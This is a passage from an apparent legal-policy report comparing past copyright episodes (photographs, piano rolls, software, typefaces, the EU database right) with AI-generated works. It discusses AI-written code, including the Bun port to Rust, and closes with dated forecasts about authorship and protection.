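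Three of the four explanations fail for typefaces, which were excluded from copyright even though designers said they spent thousands of hours drawing letters, a manufacturer wanted the right, and an old category was available. The fourth, the statute's wording, is only slightly better, because the general definition of pictorial works could have covered typefaces and the House committee's report excluded them.

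Almost every printer and publisher depended on typefaces, so copyright in typefaces would have exposed more people to lawsuits just for using them than copyright in photographs. A similar concern appears in other episodes, where roll makers obtained a compulsory licence, German manufacturers kept the right to use photographs on their goods, and judges let software companies copy commands and interfaces that customers relied on.

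Who stood to be harmed doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. Ingres and other French artists objected to copyright in photographs and lost. In the United States, nobody organised against protecting computer output, but it got no special protection because nobody organised in favour. On this record, the strength of the opposition better predicts how narrow a right will be than whether lawmakers will create one.

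### The European database right

Supporters of investment-based rights say these rights lead people to produce more. The European Union tested this claim in 1996, when it gave database makers a sui generis right if they had invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment renews it.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reports that British copyright had protected databases for the labour that went into them, while continental countries required an intellectual creation, and that Britain produced more databases. The EU adopted the stricter continental standard for copyright and created the new right for databases that did not meet it. It also hoped to catch up with the United States. Lawmakers again gave up a category that had worked, which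 counts against the explanation based on fit.

The EU's database right had disappointing results. The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) measured production by entries in a commercial directory, which listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* quotes the paper's finding that Europe produced nearly one database for every two American ones in 1996 and one for every three in 2004. The United States had no such right. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on production.

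It reached the same conclusion in 2018. The directory for 2013 listed 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones, a ratio of about 1 to 3.1, which had barely changed since 2004.

This does not prove that the right had no effect. Nobody has to register a database, the directory misses many of them, and no one can observe what would have happened in Europe without the right. The EU's court also narrowed the right in 2004. In one survey, most owners said the directive had not influenced their decisions to invest, but 50.8 percent of those who answered a public consultation said the right encouraged investment or production. Any effect was probably too small to show up in poor data.

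The right survived anyway. In 2005 the Commission expected considerable resistance from the industry if it proposed repeal, and publishers told it that the right was crucial to them. Section 9(3) in Britain has few such defenders and may be repealed. Lobbying may therefore be a better explanation of which rights last than of which are created.

The European database right also did not spread to the United States. Only European makers can claim it, and a similar condition in the American chip law had led other countries to copy that law, but the European condition did not. Members of Congress introduced several database bills but passed none, partly because they worried about creating property in data and thought existing law was enough.

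### How long the law took

The time between a new product and a settled rule depends heavily on the dates used. The next table shows it in years, measured three ways.

| Episode | First use to first official rule | First use to settled rule | Large sales or first big dispute to settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, US | 26 (1839–1865) | 45 (1839–1884) | 30 (1854–1884) |
| Photographs, France and Britain | 23 (1839–1862) | 23 (1839–1862) | 8 (1854–1862) |
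| Photographs, Germany | 37 (1839–1876) | 126 (1839–1965) | 111 (1854–1965) |
| Piano rolls, US | 6 (1882–1888) | 27 (1882–1909) | 7 (1902–1909) |
| Programs, US | 0 (1964) | 19 (1964–1983) | 14 (1969–1983) |
| Computer output, US | 17 (1956–1973) | 69 (1956–2025) | 3 (2022–2025) |
| Computer output, Britain | 29 (1956–1985) | 32 (1956–1988) | 3 (1985–1988) |
| Median | 23 | 32 | 8 |

The start dates for photographs are 1839, when the process became public, and 1854, when card portraits appeared. The end dates are those of the statutes and high-court rulings on classification. Germany's is 1965, when its present two-level system began. For piano rolls, the start date is either 1882, when Harry Kennedy received a licence fee, or 1902, when American output had reached at least a million rolls. The end date is either 1888, the year of the trial ruling, or 1909, the year of the statute.

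For programs, the period starts with either the first registrations in 1964 or IBM's decision in 1969 to supply software separately from its machines, and it ends with *Apple v. Franklin*. The zero is artificial, because companies were writing programs before 1964. For computer output, the period starts with "Push Button Bertha" in both countries. In the United States it ends with either the Copyright Office's 1973 rule or the *Thaler* appeal, which settled only that a machine cannot be an author. In Britain it ends with either the ruling on the *Express* grids or the 1988 Act.

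The median wait for a settled rule is 32 years if counted from the invention, but 8 years if counted from the first big market. The same change moves American computer output from the second-longest wait to a tie for the shortest. The choice of starting date can therefore make copyright law appear to react slowly or quickly.

The waits in the second column also get shorter, from 45 years for American photographs to 27 for piano rolls and 19 for programs, but whether the law was speeding up depends on which cases and dates are counted. Computer output doesn't fit the trend. Programs don't either if the count runs to 1994, when the TRIPS agreement extended their status to most of the world, because their wait is then 30 years. The start dates are just as open to argument. Wu places the first rolls in the late 1890s, which would cut their wait to roughly twelve years, but manufacturers were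 selling songs on rolls well before that.

The interval between a Supreme Court ruling and the legislation that followed is less sensitive to such choices. Congress passed the piano-roll licence about a year after *White-Smith*, and the film amendment the year after *Ben Hur*. In both cases, each side knew its legal position after the ruling and a deal followed quickly, as one would expect from Wu's argument about uncertainty. But these are only two cases from the same few years, and several of the same lawyers and lobbyists took part in both.

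### Few cases, and connected ones

The six cases are too few to tell the four explanations apart. Even if each of the five features in the first table were only yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most six of those. Changing one doubtful entry, such as whether American photographers had a lobby in 1865, would strengthen or weaken an entire explanation.

Earlier episodes also influenced later ones. According to Farley, *Nottage* was the only case Miller relied on to decide who the author of a photograph was, so the American and British photography rulings are not independent evidence. When CONTU recommended copyright for programs, it had in mind the record piracy that followed the piano-roll ruling. In its 1984 ruling on home video recorders, the Supreme Court cited *White-Smith* as part of a long practice of leaving new technology to Congress.

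Hindsight affects the choice of cases as well. These episodes are well known because they led to a famous ruling or a new statute, while products that copyright absorbed without a dispute left little to study. Including typefaces and databases only partly corrects this, because lawyers remember them for their odd outcomes. The coding is also subject to hindsight, since anyone who fills in the tables already knows how each case ended.

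## Which features recur for AI outputs, and the forecasts they support

Anyone filling in the same columns for AI has to work without hindsight, since nobody knows how the episode will end. The entries also depend on the product, because illustrators, musicians and software companies want different things from copyright and face different opponents.

### Human choice, often present and hard to prove

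After a video by the AI artist Antrofrog went viral, some viewers declared that they could take its character for themselves because AI works have no copyright. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, suspects that such viewers are often wrong, because many of these characters began as traditional artwork and their makers used AI only to animate them.

A hand-drawn character has an author regardless of what happens to it later, but viewers can't tell from a video whether someone drew the character or generated it from a prompt. Authorship was easier to prove for photographs. Once American judges accepted almost any choice of viewpoint or moment as enough for authorship, a claimant had to show little more than who held the camera.

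People who use AI need records of what they contributed. Several Chinese claimants lost because they lacked such records. American businesses are also responding to this need. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, they now document what their engineers contribute and keep people involved in high-value projects.

Even good records don't settle which choices count. A paper published by the Antonin Scalia Law School in Virginia looks to photography for an answer. In 2006, a New York court found that a photograph can be original in its rendition (angle, light and so on), its timing or its creation of the subject. The paper would apply all three tests to AI images, with protection running from thin to thick, and concludes that for now most outputs are too detached from the user's creativity to qualify. Creation of the subject carries over best, since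 a user can supply a drawing or build a scene, and timing carries over worst, since an image generator has no passing moment to capture.

The same uncertainty would return in any infringement suit. Skaist (2026), in *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works*, argues that a court comparing an AI-assisted work with an alleged copy should ignore whatever the AI contributed, because a match in those parts is not evidence that anyone copied a person's expression. This resembles the filtering step Judge Walker devised for software in *Altai*. The approach is logical, but it would make a suit over one picture as laborious as that case.

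Members of the public seem readier than the Copyright Office to credit the user. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) ran a juried exhibition with 432 people. Some made pictures with an AI model and others judged them, with rewards for the ten best. Participants mostly named the model's users and the artists whose work had trained it as authors, and were less inclined to name the model or the company behind it. The people who made the pictures were less likely to call themselves authors than the judges were to call them that. A legislator who followed these answers would have to divide authorship of each picture between its user and a very large number of artists.

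### Who wants protection, and who objects

The photographers of the 1860s and the composers of 1906 were selling works that others copied. Few people who make AI pictures are in that position. Jason Allen says he is, but Guadamuz finds that many AI artists want attention and do not care about copyright, and that some let anyone reuse their characters and tools. AI companies also showed little interest when the British government consulted on section 9(3).

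The opponents are much better organised than Ingres and his fellow signatories were. British creative groups supplied template letters that many respondents to the consultation used. Some respondents told the UK government that removing the clause might discourage AI development, which they considered a benefit. The same groups helped to end ministers' original preference for a broad copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out for owners.

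In software, by contrast, free-software developers and their commercial rivals have a common interest in some copyright protection for AI-written code. The licences that the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) promotes depend on copyright. They include copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms to others. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that nobody can attach licence terms to a program that has no copyright.

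Neither has yet asked Congress for it, as far as public sources show. The technology industry's lobbying on AI and code has mostly concerned liability. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over an AI coding tool that they said reproduced code like theirs without their names or licence terms, relying on a statute against removing such information. The federal appeals court in California ruled in September 2026 that they had to show the defendants had removed the information from a copy of an existing work, and that a similar new program without it was not enough.

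CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief urging that result. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that the ruling does not protect defendants in every case, since close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed the notice from a copy. The companies best placed to demand rights in AI-written code have so far focused on resisting claims from people whose code came earlier.

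### The category that fits, and the one that is missing

AI-assisted work needs no new category. A novel that a person wrote with some help from a chatbot is a literary work, and officials in many countries see no need to classify it differently. In 2024 the Council of the EU surveyed member states, and FSFE reports that most thought existing principles adequate. Under those principles, work generated wholly by AI could not have copyright, but work generated partly by AI might if the human input was significant. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Guadamuz sees a similar consensus emerging across China, Britain and the United States, with AI treated as a tool like Photoshop.

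Outside the handful of countries with a special clause, copyright law has no category for AI-generated work. Congress faced a similar gap in 1909 and created a new right, but composers had been demanding one for years and an entire industry was at stake. There is no similar demand for a right in AI-generated pictures and prose.

Treaties add little pressure either way. The TRIPS agreement obliges countries to protect computer programs as literary works, and a lobbyist could cite that to argue for protecting AI-written code. Opponents could reply that literary works under the Berne Convention have authors, and that whether AI-written code has an author is the point in dispute.

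### AI-written code

The software industry could lose the most from the rule on human authorship. Guadamuz collects figures on how much code AI writes. Satya Nadella said in early 2025 that AI was writing 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, and Greg Brockman put OpenAI's share at about 80 percent. One industry estimate puts the share across all new code at around half.

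These numbers measure different things, and none of them separates a line that an engineer dictated from a module that an agent designed. Even a quarter would be a lot of code with uncertain copyright status. In the loosest way of working, which programmers call "vibe coding", a person describes a program in plain language and the AI writes every line.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thinks software copyright may already have ended. Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026) reprints the abstract, which divides AI-written code into three kinds. Some repeats other people's proprietary code, and the user loses protection even for original parts mixed with it. Some repeats open-source code, whose licence may require the user to make the whole program open source. The rest is new code with no human author.

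The argument is strongest for new code, which is presumably most of the code at issue. The other two claims are too broad. American law withholds copyright only from the parts of a work that use older material unlawfully, so one infringing routine need not remove protection from the rest of a million-line program. Many open-source licences, including the popular MIT licence, let people use the code in closed products. Even new code may contain human expression if a person edited it or decided how its parts fit together.

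The main case for protecting AI outputs rests on human selection and arrangement. In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Edward Lee (2026) accepts for argument's sake that an AI wrote every line of a program. Courts have long protected an original selection and arrangement of individually unprotected elements, and the Copyright Office did the same with the pages of *Zarya of the Dawn*. Lee argues that someone who structures a program's modules, or designs what appears on its screen, is an author in the same way. The resulting copyright is thin and stops only near-identical copies. If that proves inadequate, he suggests that Congress consider a limited sui generis right.

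Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* suggests that an author might qualify for protection by creatively selecting and connecting many blocks of AI-written code. Combining two or three blocks, or using a standard architecture, probably would not be enough.

Lee's route has two weak points. Under *Altai*, a court filters out any structure dictated by efficiency, so better-engineered software may have less left to protect. The route also depends on a person having done the structuring. Someone who asks an agent for a booking system and accepts the architecture it proposes has made a single selection, as Allen did.

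Thin protection would still cover the theft of an entire program, the case companies fear most. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally posted 500,000 lines of internal code for Claude on the code-sharing site GitHub, and sent copyright notices to get copies taken down. Lee quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, as saying there is "no more manually written code anywhere at the company". If the Copyright Office's view of prompts applies and no human arranged or edited the code, it is hard to see what legal basis the notices had. On Lee's view they could be valid, because the people who reposted the files copied all of the code, including its arrangement.

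Companies can fall back on trade secrecy, which requires no author. It protects information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) reports that some practising lawyers doubt that code entered into or generated by a public chatbot meets that condition. An accidental leak can also end the protection. Avery Williams, a litigator, pointed out that copyright used to protect a program after a leak, but that it doesn't if AI wrote the program.

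Guadamuz draws the broadest conclusion from the figures. He argues that if AI works have no copyright, as is popularly believed, the products of one of the world's most profitable industries are gradually entering the public domain, which undermines the licences, valuations and mergers that rely on ownership. He sees three possibilities: much software goes unprotected, the law adapts to the change, or existing rules can already accommodate it. He also notes that the commonly cited refusals of copyright are all American.

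He is right that lawmakers cannot treat the matter as academic, but it is less clear that they must act. John Hersey made the opposite argument to CONTU in 1978, when software companies relied on secrecy and were growing quickly. Much commercial software now runs on the seller's own servers, so customers never receive a copy they could duplicate. Given the industry's profits, a change would matter to many people, but those profits are not evidence that the industry needs copyright.

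### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, shows how hard it can be to tell which parts of a program are human work. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in about a year, in the programming language Zig, before language models could help. By the time Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, it had recurring memory errors, many of which the Rust language prevents automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust in eleven days in May.

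Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old code should map onto the new language, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. Other Claude instances then traced how long the program needed each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, about sixty copies of Claude worked in parallel through all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and at least two others, which couldn't see its reasoning, looked for mistakes. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

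Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the AI bill at roughly $165,000.

Sumner wanted a mechanical port, Rust that looked as if someone had run the Zig through a converter. That choice helps any copyright claim because the human expression in the old program survives in the new one, just as a novelist keeps copyright in a novel that a machine translates into French. The table shows how an American court might divide the new program.

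| Part of the Rust version | Who made the choices | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Division into files and routines, taken from the hand-written Zig | Sumner and other programmers | Protected, apart from whatever function or efficiency dictated |
| The part that Sumner first ported from esbuild, an older tool | Mostly esbuild's developers | Their copyright, which Bun uses under licence |
| Zig that AI wrote before the port | Claude, at the team's direction | Doubtful |
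| The wording of the Rust statements | Claude | Unprotected on the Copyright Office's view |
| Decisions about when to release memory | Claude, with Sumner reading them over | Probably unprotected, since they are mostly functional |
| The porting guide | Sumner and Claude | Perhaps protected as a text, but the method in it is free to all |

The row about AI-written Zig is hard to assess because nobody outside the project knows how much of that code there is. In the press report *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, Sumner says that the team had not typed code themselves "for many months", and that this was largely true even before Anthropic bought the company. Some of the carried-over expression that looks human may therefore be machine output from the previous winter.

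Sumner's own contribution in May was skilled work, but copyright doesn't protect most of it. Deciding to port everything at once, setting reviewers against writers and testing the result against a million checks are all methods. The Copyright Office gives credit for editing AI output by hand, but Sumner deliberately corrected the process that produced the code instead. An engineer who supervises agents well may therefore have a weaker claim than one who does it clumsily.

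Bun's code is open for anyone to use, so a lawsuit is unlikely. If a closed program had the same history, a competitor who copied an old module in its new Rust form would infringe the copyright in the Zig original, but copying a routine that Claude had added would probably not infringe any copyright. A court would have to go through the project's change log to tell the two kinds of code apart, and Bun's has 6,502 entries for these eleven days.

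A looser rewrite gives a different result. Since 2012, Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet, a small library that detects a text file's character encoding. Its original author released it under a copyleft licence. According to Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*, Blanchard wrote a design document, started from an empty folder, told Claude not to base anything on copyleft code, and released the rewrite under the permissive MIT licence.

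If Claude reproduced the old library from its training data, the old licence still applies. If it did not, the new library may have no copyright, leaving the MIT licence to cover nothing except perhaps Blanchard's design. Blanchard's instruction to Claude does not settle which happened, because chardet may well have been in its training data. Techdirt argues more broadly that owning a program's text matters less when anyone can commission a working substitute cheaply. That would also reduce the demand for a new right in code.

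### Features without precedent

AI outputs are cheap and compete with what people sell. The Datatron's songs were also cheap machine output, but they had no commercial importance. The Rust version of Bun cost less than 17 cents a line, and a picture costs almost nothing. Arguments for rights based on investment, such as those made for Roundell Palmer's photographers in the Crimea and for European database makers, depend on the first copy being expensive to make. They still apply to a project like Bun, but barely to a picture from a one-line prompt.

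The volume of AI output is a separate problem. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute for Bun. At that rate, it would match the length of the entire Zig program in about seven hours. No examiner could read that much, let alone sort the human parts from the rest. If every output carried a right, as every German snapshot does, people would also find it much harder to know whose permission they needed.

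Anyone could recognize a photograph or a piano roll as the product of a machine, but AI-written text and code can look like a person's, and people have a legal reason to keep quiet about using AI. In *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Lee predicts that companies will stop advertising programs as wholly AI-written. He quotes Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, who says drug companies used to claim on their websites that their AI invented medicines, but after Thaler's case "all that stuff fell off the internet."

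In practice, the rule against protecting AI-generated work may apply mainly to people who admit that AI generated it. A defendant can demand the records, but most ownership claims never reach a court. This could be the most important difference from the older episodes, because composers had to go to Congress when the law visibly failed them, while a software company can put a copyright notice on AI-written code and leave it there unless someone objects.

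The last new feature is how little direction an agent needs. The nearest precedent is the overnight weather charts of the 1980s, but a programmer decided in advance what those charts would look like. An agent may choose the design, look things up and pick its own tools. Baker McKenzie's *Vibe coding legal pitfalls when AI agents write software* doubts that even the British clause could be applied to this situation. The person who typed the goal, the company that runs the agent and the firm that supplies it could each claim to have made the necessary arrangements.

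### Six forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own rough estimates, made in December 2026. Each is the chance that the statement in the first column will be true by the deadline.

| Forecast | Deadline | Test | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major jurisdiction accepts a machine as author | End of 2031 | No statute or top-court ruling in the US, Britain, the EU, China, Japan or India names an AI system as the author of a work | 95% |
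| American law accepts authorship by instruction | End of 2030 | A federal court or the Copyright Office accepts as author of a single picture or text someone who only gave instructions and chose among results | 55% |
| Britain repeals section 9(3) | End of 2029 | An Act ending the protection for new works receives royal assent | 45% |
| No general right in AI-generated output | End of 2031 | Neither the US, Britain nor the EU enacts a new related or sui generis right in such output | 90% |
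| A statutory licence for AI training | End of 2030 | A G20 country has a law in force that lets developers train without owners' consent at a rate set under the statute | 30% |
| American courts protect mostly AI-written code | End of 2030 | A federal court, in an infringement suit, upholds copyright in a program whose lines an AI mostly wrote, because of how people arranged or directed it | 60% |

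**Machine authorship.** The law has nearly always tied rights in computer output to a human. American officials have looked for a human author since 1965, and when Parliament wanted computer output to have an owner, it chose a person. Lawmakers have never needed to treat a machine as an author to give someone rights in its work. The best reason to doubt that this will continue is that AI agents are becoming more independent. A legislature might give agents some legal standing for other purposes, such as liability for their contracts, and authorship could follow, though five years is a short time for both to happen.

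**Authorship by instruction.** American judges protected Sarony's photograph in 1884 because he had staged it elaborately, but by 1921 Learned Hand thought almost any photograph qualified. Image tools now let people change one detail and keep the rest, which strengthens their claim to authorship, and the Copyright Office expressly limited its rule on prompts to the technology of early 2025. A Beijing court has already accepted authorship by instruction. However, computer output may be a closer precedent than photographs, and the requirement that it have a human origin has held since 1973. The rule for photographs also took 37 years to loosen, much longer than the four years this forecast allows.

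The British government has said it proposes to remove section 9(3), the clause on computer-generated works, and hardly anyone defends it. The European database right survived two unfavourable reviews because publishers fought for it, but no similar group is fighting for section 9(3). The obstacle is getting the repeal through Parliament, because a bill that amends the copyright statute invites amendments on AI training. In 2025, members of Parliament used the data bill to press for rules on models trained abroad. A government that wants to avoid another such fight can leave the little-used clause in place, and a general election due by the summer of 2029 limits the time for repeal.

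Legislators have several times created rights weaker than copyright, including for photographs in Germany, for databases and, in Ukraine, for AI outputs. For photographs and databases, an industry or a government could point to work that cost money to make. That argument is much weaker for AI outputs, which cost little to generate, and the European Commission's failure to find any effect from the database right weakens the case further. More legislatures therefore seem unlikely to create such a right for unauthored AI outputs. This forecast would fail if the record labels and film studios that now oppose protection began to support it. A studio with a catalogue of wholly generated films would want to stop people copying them, and studios are experienced lobbyists.

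The precedent for **statutory licences** is the two-cent royalty that Congress set in 1909. India's committee has proposed something bolder for AI, and India accounts for most of the 30 percent forecast. Statutory licences are less likely elsewhere, mainly because copyright owners there are organised around the right to refuse, and some already have licensing deals they prefer to a fixed price. The UK government proposes to leave the licensing market alone for now. Congress acted in 1909 partly because there was no working licensing market, so each private deal makes a statutory price harder to justify.

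When programs were new, proposals for a special right failed, and judges put software in an existing category and then narrowed its protection. Under Lee's argument, judges could do the same with AI-written code, upholding a copyright but keeping it thin. Lemley's abstract raises the possibility that the industry may instead persuade Congress to change the law. The United States seems unlikely to create a separate right for code by the end of 2031 (perhaps 7 percent, by this reference's own estimate), because companies that can still claim ordinary copyright have little reason to ask for a shorter right with conditions.

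The greater risk to the forecast on code is that no suitable case reaches court. A company whose program is mostly AI-written could lose its ownership by suing, so its lawyers may prefer to rely on trade secrets or sue only over older modules that people wrote. Competitors may also stop copying programs if an AI agent can write them a substitute in a few days.
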